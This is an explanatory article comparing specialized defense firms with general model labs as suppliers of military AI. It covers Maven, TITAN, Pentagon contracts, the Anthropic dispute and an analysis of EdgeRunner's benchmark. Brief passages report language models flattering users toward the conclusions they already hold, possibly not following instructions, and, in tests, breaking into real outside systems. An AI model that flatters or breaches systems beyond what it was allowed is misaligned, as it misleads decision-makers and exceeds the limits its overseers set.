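# Specialized Defense AI Firms or General Model Labs as the Military's Main AI Suppliers

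## What the two kinds of supplier sell to militaries

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort surveillance footage, draft paperwork, plan operations, find targets and steer drones. They buy much of it from private companies, which fall roughly into two groups. Specialized defense firms mainly build software, AI or weapons for armed forces. Palantir, Anduril and Shield AI in the United States and Helsing in Germany are among the best-known newer firms. General model labs train large general-purpose AI models and sell them mostly to civilians, but also to governments. OpenAI, Google and xAI supply the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since 2025. Anthropic also supplied it until 2026.

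Officials, companies and their critics disagree about which kind of supplier a military can more safely rely on. Their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what each kind delivers, because the two seldom sell the same product.

Labs sell foundation models, which they train on a very broad range of data and which others can then adapt to many tasks. The most capable are called frontier models. Militaries mainly buy large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude. On its own, such a model has no drone feed, map of friendly forces or weapon. Militaries mostly use it for decision support, in which the AI summarizes, ranks or recommends and a person decides.

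Defense firms sell the systems built around AI models, including drones and aircraft. Palantir's best-known military product is a software platform that combines military data, AI models and users in one system. Shield AI sells autonomy software, which flies or steers a vehicle without a remote pilot. This software usually runs on a computer aboard the vehicle, called edge deployment, because an enemy can jam a radio link to a distant data center. Anduril and Helsing sell both autonomy software and the drones and aircraft that run it. Some of these products may be autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further human action once activated; the ability to hold formation autonomously is not enough to qualify.

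### One intelligence report, layer by layer

Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting. Suppose a US drone films a truck under some trees, and the truck may be carrying a missile launcher. The truck is invented, but its path through Maven follows *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

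The drone's camera is the sensor layer, and it is one of many data sources. In 2024, the version of Maven at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 separate sources. Some of the data does not come from military sensors. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) lists data brokers and the open web among the platform's inputs.

Next, a computer-vision model scans the video and draws a yellow box around the truck. The model is much narrower than a chatbot and is trained to recognize particular objects in images. Under a 2022 arrangement, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, a US government body, took charge of producing these models for Maven. Commercial companies also work on this step, and Toh and Mullins name Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a computer-vision specialist. A human analyst then confirms or rejects the model's label.

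The confirmed box appears on Palantir's platform, on a map that also shows radar returns, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces and civilians. Before Maven, analysts used separate terminals and sometimes carried printouts between them. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, said people spent about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it.

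The analyst now types a question in plain English, asking whether similar trucks have stopped at this spot before. Palantir's software passes the question to a language model from one of the labs. According to a former Maven technology chief cited by CSIS, such a model can take in thousands of detections, find patterns in them over time and help develop possible courses of action.

The lab has not trained the model on secret files, so the model has to get them another way. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes the usual method, retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches a secure library that holds only documents the analyst has clearance to read. It passes the relevant passages to the model with the question, and the model answers from them. Many such systems then erase the exchange. An analyst who works on Iraq cannot get the model to reveal the names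 of agents in China, because those names are in neither the library nor the model. A cloud company owns the servers, so it is another supplier.

If the truck looks like a target, a recommendation algorithm in the platform lists the aircraft or other weapons that could reach it and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. An officer picks one and orders the strike from the same screen. The weapon may come from an old arms manufacturer or a newer firm such as Anduril, and it may carry autonomy software from another company. Afterwards the sensors film the result.

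A single report has by now passed through products from perhaps half a dozen suppliers, and an error in one can carry through to the next. If the vision model mistakes a water tanker for a launcher and the analyst agrees, the language model will describe a launcher and the algorithm will rank weapons to use against one. A better language model would not necessarily catch the error, since it may receive only the vision model's label.

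The public figures on Maven give little indication of how often this happens. An anonymous official at the geospatial agency told Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on the project, that computer vision makes targeting ten times faster and that language models make it another five times faster. An assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 found that an Army targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven could match one of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. Both findings, which CSIS reports, concern speed and staffing, not whether the targets were the right ones.

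### Project Maven and the return of the labs

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring commercial AI to its troops, and Google was an early partner. Google withdrew in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested. Palantir, a defense firm, took over the work and has remained the main industrial partner on what was for several years the most prominent American military AI project.

Maven Smart System, the platform that grew out of the project, spread quickly. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that a five-year contract in May 2024 extended it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations by region or function. By May 2025 it reportedly had more than 20,000 users, and the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract had passed $1 billion. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve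 Feinberg ordered that it become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the defense budget. By September it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office in charge, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, has been renamed the Super Intelligence Office after a presidential order that agencies drop the term "artificial intelligence."

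In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office, then called the CDAO, announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend, and actual spending can be far lower. The four companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a multi-step task instead of only answering a question. Albon (2025) pointed out in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that officials did not specify the missions, though the department had earlier expressed interest in intelligence analysis, logistics and campaign planning. The contract brought Google back into military AI seven years after its employees had pressured it to leave.

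In February 2026, the Pentagon reached agreements with xAI and OpenAI for classified work. That same month it broke with Anthropic over the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On May 1 it announced a larger group, which the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some accounts give seven companies instead of eight because Oracle joined later that day, as the trade publication Breaking Defense (2026) explained.

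The official release calls all eight "frontier artificial intelligence companies," but they sell very different things. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, train leading models. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle matter here mainly for their cloud services, and Nvidia mainly for its chips, though Nvidia also publishes models. Reflection, a startup backed by Nvidia, had not publicly released any model by July, according to Elizabeth Warren (2026), a US senator who wrote to the defense secretary about the agreements.

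All eight companies may deploy on networks that the Pentagon rates at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 holds information classified up to "secret," according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), and Level 7 is above it. The companies agreed to "lawful operational use," but Warren complained that the department had shared almost nothing else about the contracts, and asked whether all eight had signed the same terms. Outsiders can therefore tell from these documents which companies have permission to supply classified systems, but not what each model is used for on them.

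Most Pentagon employees use the labs' products on GenAI.mil, a less secret internal web portal that the department opened in December 2025 for its more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. At first it offered only Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok joined it on August 31, 2026. ChatGPT's approval took months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026) in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. The versions on the portal are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data (Impact Level 5). The Pentagon expects people to use ChatGPT there for planning, policy, logistics and administration, and the portal is not meant for selecting targets.

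The portal's size is easier to establish than its usefulness. The War Department reported 1.3 million users and "hundreds of thousands of agents" in the first five months. But in September an anonymous official complained that it was impossible to build agents there or to connect the portal to an inbox. The official also said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a private Claude subscription. This is only one person's account, reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), but it is a reason not to treat the number of users as a measure of dependence.

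### Drone wingmen, ground stations and a European firm

The defense firms' recent awards are for machines. On June 17, 2026, the US Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics, an established maker of military drones, to build its first Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. The first batch is for air-to-air combat. The two companies beat Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. The Air Force has not disclosed the order's size or cost, but Mehta and Marrow (2026), in *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen*, estimated a price below $30 million per aircraft, based on an official's remark that the target was about a third of the price of an F-35.

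The Air Force is buying the aircraft's autonomy software separately, so the firm that builds a given drone may not write the software that flies it. Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace, a subsidiary of the arms manufacturer RTX, are still competing to provide the software. None of the three is a general model lab. Anduril could end up building drones, supplying the software, or both.

The Army's September 1 order for TITAN divides the work differently, between Palantir, which is primarily a software company, and Anduril, which builds the hardware. TITAN, short for Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node, is a truck-mounted station that gathers data from satellites, aircraft, drones and ground sensors and turns it into suggested targets for long-range weapons. The order is worth $192 million, with $127 million going to Palantir and its partners and $65 million to Anduril (Lawrence,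 2026, *Army's TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award*). The Army already has ten systems and expects eight more within 18 months. Palantir beat RTX for the lead role in 2024.

TITAN combines several layers of the truck example in one vehicle. Its AI filters incoming data and flags possible targets, an analyst approves or rejects each one, and the approved targets go to units that can fire. Major Dell Barnes, a product manager, compared the job to finding one particular needle in a basket of needles, which analysts once had to examine one by one. Officials said the system worked at an exercise in the Mojave Desert in August, where it passed targets over Lattice, Anduril's networking software, but they were vague about what still needed fixing.

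Helsing, a defense firm that began as an AI company, now sells weapons too. Its HX-2 was one of two types of German attack drone that passed live-fire trials in November 2026. *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026) reports that the military's procurement office expected the first deliveries before the end of the year. In October the company began offering two air-defense missiles at under $100,000 a shot, together with the AI software that organizes the interceptions (Sprenger, 2026, *Helsing unveils interceptor missiles designed to chase Russia's fast-flying Geran drones*).

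Helsing's software also runs on other companies' aircraft. Centaur, its AI agent for air combat, flew aboard a Swedish Gripen E fighter over the Baltic Sea and maneuvered against opponents beyond visual range. Helsing describes the flight as the first publicly known time an AI has piloted a fully operational fighter jet. Helsing and Saab, which makes the Gripen, have also developed electronic warfare software for the Eurofighter.

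Helsing makes its own AI and weapons, but it needs partners for its planned combat aircraft, the CA-1 Europa. Helsing (2026) announced in February that Hensoldt, a German sensor manufacturer, will provide the radar, the optical sensors and the software that merges their data, while Helsing's Centaur will enable the aircraft to carry out missions by itself. The two companies are also working with Norway's Kongsberg on a constellation of surveillance satellites.

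### Where the two kinds overlap

The labs and the defense firms also depend on each other. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CBS News that his company was the first to put its models on the government's classified cloud. To do so, Anthropic relied on a 2024 deal under which Palantir ran the secure software and Amazon Web Services ran the servers. For more than a year, Claude was one of the few language models approved for the Pentagon's classified networks. Officers who used Claude inside Maven were using both a general model lab's product and a defense firm's.

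Defense firms also build on the general labs' models. Some labs publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A defense firm can fine-tune one, which means training it further for a narrower purpose. EdgeRunner AI fine-tuned an open-weight model from OpenAI to produce EdgeRunner 20B, a model for military users. In Europe, Helsing has a partnership with the French lab Mistral. Mistral's *Helsing develops next-generation AI systems for European defense* (2026) says that the two companies are working on models that connect what a machine sees, the language its operator uses and the actions it takes.

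A few companies fit neither definition well. SpaceX launches military satellites and now owns a model lab. Ask Sage does about 65 percent of its business with the Defense Department, but its product gives government users secure access to other companies' commercial models. Under a rule such as "buy only from defense firms," the Pentagon would still use the labs' models through an intermediary.

It makes more sense to ask which firm controls each layer, meaning which one can change a product, withdraw it or prevent its replacement. The removal of Claude offers some evidence about the model layer. After the break with Anthropic, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that he could not simply switch on other models, because classified systems take so much work to integrate. By September he said that the transition was about 90 percent complete and that the Maven work had moved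 "months ago," with ChatGPT and Grok now in use there. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the replacement was complete and had not affected operations. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) also reports that he listed the current models as those of xAI, OpenAI and Google, plus open-weight ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron. People who build applications on the system choose among them.

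Both men have an interest in making the change sound easy, and as late as October Toh and Mullins doubted that the military had ended its reliance on Claude. But the reports they link to about the military's difficulties date mostly from March, before most of the migration. On balance, the Pentagon seems able to replace a language model in about half a year, with some difficulty, if it has other labs to turn to.

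Nobody has run the same test on the platform, Maven Smart System, which Palantir owns and licenses to the military. As Maven absorbs older systems, the military has fewer to fall back on. Palantir can now replace one lab's model with another's, with the Pentagon's approval, but the labs have no such power over Palantir. That gives Palantir a stronger position than the labs in this system, even though they are larger and better known.

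In November 2026 Helsing gave Germany's military procurement office the source code of MissionOSBw, the mission software at the core of a German project for uncrewed combat aircraft. Großwald's *Helsing Hands BAAINBw the MissionOSBw Source Code* (2026) describes the software as state-owned. If the office has enough engineers who understand the code, it could in principle inspect the software, change it or ask another company to maintain it.

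## The case for specialized defense firms

Some of the most outspoken advocates of specialized defense firms run or finance small American startups. Andrew Markoff, a former Marine special operator, co-founded Smack Technologies, which makes planning software for commanders. Jason Rathje, a former Air Force acquisitions officer, leads webAI's public-sector division. Sherman Williams, a Navy veteran, invests in such companies through his firm, AIN Ventures, and stands to profit if militaries buy from them. All three set out their views in Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI*, published during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

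The dispute was good for their business. Stone (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that Smack, which then had 19 people, and EdgeRunner AI were suddenly hearing from the military and from investors who had previously shown no interest. Smack raised $32 million and then another $61 million in August, according to Dina (2026) in *Smack Technologies raises $61m*.

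The startups' arguments are about a system's purpose, the data it was trained on, where it runs and whether its maker will keep supplying it. The leaders of larger firms such as Anduril and Palantir have focused mainly on whether the supply will continue.

### A job narrow enough to check

Markoff traces Smack's main product, Omega, to a problem he had near Mosul in 2016. His unit faced thousands of possible targets with few weapons, and he kept working out in his head whether to bomb a target now or save the bomb for something worse. *Defense startup's AI aims to make every munition count* (Terrill, 2026) describes how Omega handles a larger version of this problem. A commander uploads intelligence and planning documents and selects factors such as the units involved and the boundaries of the operation. The software then proposes which targets to strike over a month or two, and in what order,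 and lists the advantages and drawbacks of each option. Markoff says people sometimes need about a month to write such a plan.

A narrow job of this kind is easier to test, because people can list the conditions a correct answer has to meet. For example, a plan can't use more missiles than the force has, a jamming aircraft has to arrive before the bombers it protects, and a tanker has to be near enough to refuel them. A tester can check these conditions in thousands of invented battles. Writing such a list for a chatbot that answers questions on any subject would be much harder.

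Omega's design should help too, if it works as Markoff described it to DefenseScoop in *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype* (2026). Omega combines small models for particular military tasks with classical planning algorithms, which search through possible sequences of actions by fixed rules. These algorithms are deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same plan, and an engineer can trace how the plan was produced. Omega uses outside language models in only a few places, each with a narrow role.

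Markoff told Defense One that models like Claude "have no way to optimize between those goals" and cannot do the detailed calculations of time and space. That is too strong, because a general model can write or run a planning program that does the calculations. But the program would still be easier to check than the language model, which supports Markoff's choice to have the program do most of the planning. Such checks would not catch errors in the program's input, such as an outdated report that a building is a barracks.

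Critics can also object that a system built for one job may fail when conditions change. If an enemy starts using a decoy that nobody had thought of, software designed around earlier wars may keep producing neat plans that no longer make sense. Markoff treats deception as normal and expects adversaries to flood the battlefield with false data, so Smack validates new data before any model learns from it. Smack also runs many small models, so it can retrain only the one that needs it. This should shorten the time to a fix, but the officers using the software still have to notice the new decoy when it first appears.

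Some defense firms' products have reportedly failed in military trials, so a narrow purpose does not guarantee reliability. Smack's latest contract, with US Special Operations Command, is for a prototype and worth up to $7.5 million. Markoff expects Omega to move into production in several services within months, but most public information about Omega's performance comes from him.

### What military experts add

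Markoff told reporters that "there is no training set for World War Three." Language models learn from text, and he says that knowledge such as when to keep an aircraft waiting for a target that may never appear "doesn't exist in doctrinal manuals." Smack partly uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and receives a score for each. Someone has to decide which actions score well, and an officer who has experienced nearly running out of bombs would presumably do this better than a software engineer.

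Rathje says that labs build frontier models to answer millions of kinds of questions for billions of users, while armed forces often need systems tuned for particular tasks, such as logistics planning, equipment maintenance or intelligence analysis.

Experience can also mislead. Markoff fought an enemy without an air force, and a war against China would look very different. The labs can hire veterans too. Both points raise the question of whether military training measurably improves a model.

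### EdgeRunner 20B against GPT-5

In October 2025, EdgeRunner AI published one of the few detailed comparisons, *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025). The company fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which is small enough to run on a good laptop, on 1.6 million military records and compared the result with GPT-5, then one of the best models.

The records came from military documents and websites rather than straight from soldiers. Language models turned this material into questions and answers, and another model corrected or discarded the weak ones. The result is close to the material that Markoff considers inadequate. Military experts played a larger part in the tests. Three Army officers vetted the questions on combat arms (mainly infantry), combat medicine and general military knowledge, and a former Army cyber expert wrote the cyber questions without AI.

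Both models answered at three reasoning settings, which control how much a model reasons before answering. A third AI model compared each answer with the official one and marked it correct, partly correct or incorrect. The company withheld the absolute scores and published only errors relative to GPT-5's. The table converts them into a comparison at each setting, where −27% means EdgeRunner 20B's error rate was 27 percent lower than GPT-5's.

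| Test set | Questions | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms | 180 | −5%, tie | −27%, tie | −35%, win |
| Combat medic | 446 | −8%, tie | +32%, tie | +69%, loss |
| Cyber | 142 | +24%, tie | +39%, tie | −9%, tie |
| General military | 5,000 | +5%, loss | −5%, win | −5%, win |

EdgeRunner 20B won three of the twelve comparisons, lost two and tied seven. That is a good result for such a small model, but the paper's full title claims "military task parity with GPT-5," which the ties do not support.

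A tie means only that the difference was not statistically significant. The test produces a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good. The company named a winner only when p was below 0.05. On the cyber set at the medium setting, EdgeRunner 20B's error was 39 percent higher, but p was 0.42, so two equally good models would show a gap that large or larger about 42 percent of the time.

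The cyber test's 142 questions were too few to show which model was better. If GPT-5 missed 6 of them, for example, EdgeRunner 20B's 39 percent higher error rate would mean about 8 misses, and a difference of two questions could easily be luck. The paper gives a standard error of 56 percentage points for the 39 percent figure. Within the usual rough range of two standard errors either way, EdgeRunner 20B could make anywhere from 73 percent fewer errors than GPT-5 to 152 percent more. The general military set had 5,000 questions, enough for a gap of 5 percent to show which model was better.

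To show parity, the company would have had to choose the largest gap that wouldn't matter, say 10 percent more errors, and then use enough questions to rule out a larger one. The wins may also include some luck, because with twelve comparisons a difference can look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction, a strict adjustment for this, lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.004. Both losses remain significant at that threshold, but the only win that does is the one on the general military set at the medium setting.

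The company wrote the tests itself and keeps them secret for national security reasons, although US service members and civil servants may ask to audit them. It made three of the four test sets with a modified version of the system that had produced the training data. It removed overlapping questions, but the questions' style may still have favored its own model. Neither model could look anything up, whereas the military usually gives a language model the relevant documents. A general model given the right manual might need less military training.

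The published results also leave out the original gpt-oss-20b's scores on the military questions. Advocates of specialized data need to show how much the military training helped, and nobody outside the company can tell without those scores.

Above all, the questions test knowledge, not safe conduct. One is about how artillery units counter enemy guns while the enemy is jamming their signals. A model could answer it perfectly and still help with an unlawful order or make up a map reference. The company deferred testing when the model refuses requests. Newer general models have also overtaken GPT-5, though a specialized firm could also fine-tune a newer open-weight model.

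### Faults that come with the base model

Many of these startups do not train their own large models. Williams says they "aren't trying to out-train OpenAI" and instead adapt open models for classified use. A firm that adapts an open model can also inherit its flaws.

Pete Walker, a retired Navy commander with a doctorate in cognitive science, works at the defense firm IntelliGenesis. He told Defense One that big models often give users the answers they want to hear, because their design encourages conversation. An officer who already believes that a convoy is hostile may therefore get a well-written argument that it is. This can happen even if the company that sold the software employs veterans.

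Fine-tuning will not necessarily help. FitzGerald and colleagues ran their model on TruthfulQA, a public test based on popular misconceptions, to show that military training had not made it worse. They found no significant difference from the original model at any setting, so the training had not clearly improved it either.

The startups can reply that they control more than the model. Smack limits what outside language models do. Walker's firm is still developing a framework that uses the model to challenge the user's assumptions, with questions such as what would follow if the convoy were not hostile. A company with one kind of customer can also concentrate on the faults that matter most to that customer. These precautions are sensible, but a military could take most of them with a lab's model too. Others would go further and insulate military AI from commercial models altogether.

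### Working without a network

An enemy can jam radio links, cut cables and attack data centers. Iran has already targeted an Amazon facility in Bahrain. The labs' most capable models run in data centers, so a soldier without a connection can't use them. Williams argues that a model "85% as capable" that works on a bad network "beats GPT-5 in a data center you can't reach." That reasoning is hard to dispute for a medic at the front, though the 85 percent is not a measurement.

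Small models now run fast enough on local machines to be practical. FitzGerald and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b produced 95 tokens (pieces of words) a second on a MacBook Pro and 23 on a lighter MacBook Air, compared with 155 for GPT-5 over the internet. Even the slowest speed is faster than most people read. Omega's models also run on local machines. According to Markoff, headquarters sets the limits, and each machine keeps planning within them when communications drop, then sends its data when a connection returns.

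Rathje says defense organizations want "sovereignty" over the model, the data and the infrastructure. If an army runs a model on its own computers, the supplier cannot suddenly change it, and the army does not have to send secret questions to outside servers.

The same independence removes some safeguards. OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks only through the cloud. Katrina Mulligan, who leads the company's national security work, said this was a safeguard because autonomous systems need a model on board and a cloud model cannot be installed directly in a weapon. Mistakes are also harder to correct, because headquarters cannot switch off a faulty model on a laptop it cannot reach.

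This is a better argument for local models than for defense firms. OpenAI made the model that EdgeRunner AI adapted, and an army with enough engineers could adapt one itself. Much of the military's AI work also happens at headquarters with good network connections, where a more capable model in a data center may be the safer choice.

### Staying with the customer

The Pentagon's worry about losing a supplier grew after US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president. Emil Michael says Anthropic officials called Palantir to ask whether the military had used their models in the raid. He described this as "a whoa moment" for the Pentagon's leaders, who realized how much they depended on one company and feared it might shut off access. An Anthropic spokesperson gave a different account, telling Fortune (2026) that the company had not discussed specific operations with the department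 or expressed concerns to industry partners outside routine technical discussions. The Republic reported that Michael has said he needs "a reliable, steady partner" for work on autonomy.

Leaders of defense firms promise to be that partner. "We have chosen sides," Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, wrote as the company prepared to go public, according to Fortune (2020). In a longer extract in Nspirement, he added that Palantir stands by its partners "when it is convenient, and when it is not." Irina Raicu, an ethicist quoted by Santa Clara University, objected that Palantir's clients in law enforcement and intelligence "do not represent a different 'side' from the American public."

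Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, argues that people who want a defense company to set limits beyond the law are asking for a "corporatocracy" (Angelo, *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*, 2026). He also raises a practical objection in Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026). If every supplier set its own limits, planners would have to check each operation and tool against perhaps five companies' rules, which could cause delays and mistakes on a platform like Maven.

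Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* compares the labs with a fighter jet manufacturer, which may warn that the plane becomes unreliable above a certain G-force but does not ask the air force to guarantee that no pilot will exceed it. The comparison works for limits based on reliability, and an Anthropic official told Defense One that the company thought its models were unsafe for combat. It works less well for mass surveillance, where the risk falls on citizens who never agreed to it.

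General suppliers have sometimes withdrawn from military projects, as Google did from Project Maven in 2018. Anthropic, by contrast, rejected contract terms, but there is no public evidence that it cut off an operation. O'Brien (2026) reported that Amodei offered to help with "a smooth transition to another provider," and the Pentagon kept using Claude for months. Tech Policy Press calls the dispute a procurement disagreement, in which the military decides what to buy and companies decide what to sell.

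Semafor mentions a more alarming case, in which Elon Musk reportedly cut off Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, during a Ukrainian operation because he feared escalation. SpaceX was already a major military contractor at the time, but its defense business evidently did not prevent the decision.

A defense firm also cannot promise to keep supplying technology it gets from another company. *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that when the Pentagon turned against Anthropic, Karp acknowledged that Palantir's products were "integrated with Anthropic." Shyam Sankar later said the company had been "stuck in the middle." *Palantir CTO says he doesn't regret working with Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Palantir has since worked hard to let customers swap models safely. Michael wanted all the main labs on the same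 terms "because I need redundancy" (Fortune, 2026).

Both measures reduce the supply risk without replacing the labs. Running an open-weight model on the military's own computers reduces it further, because the lab cannot take the model back. However, the lab does not have to release the next one. A small defense firm also poses a supply risk, since it may run out of money or sell itself to a competitor.

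### Depending on one customer

Defense firms' loyalty is believable because they depend on military revenue, but that dependence also gives them less incentive to refuse a request or report bad news. Anthropic could risk its Pentagon contract because it had many other customers. A startup that sells mainly to the Pentagon might not survive losing its contract. It might also hesitate to report a failed test shortly before officials decide on its next one.

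Close ties between buyers and sellers add to the concern. Tech Transparency Project's *Inside Palantir’s Expanding Influence Operation* (2025) found that Palantir had hired many veterans of the White House, the Defense Department, the CIA and Congress, and that there was a "revolving door" between the company and the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military. Terrill's *Anduril’s Palmer Luckey envisions missiles made in car factories, underground battles* (2026) reports that Luckey now co-leads Project Meridian, a 120-day Pentagon study of future weapons and battlefields, with Musk and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich. So the founder of a company that sells autonomous drones is helping the Pentagon decide what capabilities it will need. None of this shows that either company has hidden a fault, but officials who hope to work for a supplier, or who have publicly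 backed its ideas, may be less eager to hear about one.

The startups see their closeness to the military as an advantage. "We've been the end user," Markoff says of Smack's founders, and Williams says that military buyers more easily trust founders who know operations. The startups could also reply that a firm with one big customer risks its business if its product gets that customer's soldiers killed, while a lab that lost its military contracts would still have its civilian business.

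That incentive works only if the customer finds the fault and traces it to the right company, which is difficult when half a dozen suppliers contribute to one system. It also protects the customer's own troops more than foreign civilians, who can't cancel the supplier's contract.

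## The case for general model labs

A company that sells mostly to civilians can lose a military contract and stay in business. Supporters of the general model labs see this as a safety advantage, because the labs can afford to refuse requests they consider dangerous. They also argue that the labs have the most capable models and publish safety tests of them, that the labs' many civilian users find faults early, and that employees and customers protest when they think a lab has gone too far.

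The labs first cite national defense to explain their military work. OpenAI wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that the US military "absolutely needs strong AI models" because potential adversaries are building AI into their own systems. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies. Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company, told employees in a memo that working with governments would "help democracies benefit from responsible technologies," as quoted in the Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract*.

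xAI did not respond when reporters asked about its terms with the Pentagon. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* cites an unnamed source who said that xAI had accepted "all lawful use" at any classification level. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the military may use a model for anything the law permits, whatever the supplier's own usage policy says. Elon Musk, xAI's founder, has mocked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" for their approaches to safety.

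Two claims about the labs need separate evidence, though people often merge them. One is that more capable models make fewer harmful mistakes, and the other is that labs restrain what militaries do with them. Either could be true without the other, since a lab could, for example, sell an excellent model and set no limits on its use.

### Better models and harmful mistakes

A model that can follow a longer chain of reasoning and consider more documents at once should misread fewer intelligence reports. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, seems to agree. He told Vincent that the department had been wrong to depend on a single model, because if its maker had not "kept up with the frontier", troops would have been left with a worse model.

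To test the claim properly, researchers would give several models the same realistic military tasks and count harmful errors separately from minor ones, because an ordinary accuracy score treats a misspelled village name the same as a hospital labeled as a barracks. They would also need to measure how often officers catch the errors, since a model that writes better may be more persuasive when it is wrong.

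The public evidence falls well short of that. In most of EdgeRunner AI's own comparisons, which tested only knowledge, GPT-5 tied with or lost to the company's much smaller model. Michael also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both, but user preference and speed don't measure whether the answers are correct.

*Anthropic and the Pentagon* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that the leading models differ very little. Users prefer one company's best model to its rivals' only about six times out of ten, which it calls a virtual tie. This comparison measures user preference, and it is more relevant to choosing between labs than to choosing between a lab and a defense firm.

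Google's executives have weakened the capability argument. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) that there are now "tons of models available" and that much of the technology is "commoditized." Walker also told employees that governments already have access to open-source AI. If so, a defense firm can get much of the same technology without Google. The labs can reply that their newest models are still better at hard tasks, but then they can't also play down their contribution by saying the military would have AI anyway.

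A model that makes fewer mistakes per answer may still leave the military with more mistakes in total if it is used much more. Suppose, for illustration, that a unit gives a model 1,000 reports a day and it misreads one in 100, making about ten errors. If its replacement misreads only one in 1,000, the unit may trust it with 50,000 reports a day and get about 50 errors, with fewer people checking each report. A person familiar with the labs' Pentagon talks raised a similar worry with Axios, asking whether a one-in-a-million chance of unpredictable behavior might be too high if the result was catastrophic. At that rate, the chance of at least one such failure over a million independent uses is about 63 percent.

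Greater capability can also make a failure more serious. In 2026, models from Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into real outside systems during tests, which weaker models might not have managed.

### What the labs doubt about their own models

The basic problem is that a language model can "hallucinate," or confidently give false information. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in its lawsuit against the Pentagon, attributes this partly to the way a model writes. It samples each response from a range of likely ones instead of following fixed rules, so the same question asked twice can get different answers. Two officers who ask an hour apart whether a convoy is military might be told different things.

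Defense One reports that Pentagon officials had deep reservations about hallucination and about models that may "not follow instructions," but deployed Anthropic's model widely because they were anxious to give people some generative AI to use.

Hallucination and excessive agreement with users can both persist in the models that defense firms adapt, so they count against using any supplier's language models for combat decisions. General model labs at least control the original training, where they have the best chance of reducing both problems.

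The labs' own staff disagree about how far to trust the models. An Anthropic official told Defense One that the company considered them unsafe for combat, but its formal position is narrower. Amodei wrote that frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons," but in the same statement he included operational planning among the uses of Claude he supported. Planning a strike is arguably part of combat, so if the official was right, some of the work Anthropic supported was unsafe too.

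A Google DeepMind researcher, speaking anonymously, warned that the company was supplying "general-purpose models and not models that are specifically trained or evaluated" for surveillance or weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). OpenAI says it initially stayed out of classified work because its safeguards were not ready, and that they were ready by February 2026.

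This openness is one of the better arguments for the labs, since a buyer is safer with a supplier who admits where the product fails, but it helps only if the buyer listens. Amodei says that Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on making autonomous weapons more reliable, and that the Pentagon did not accept.

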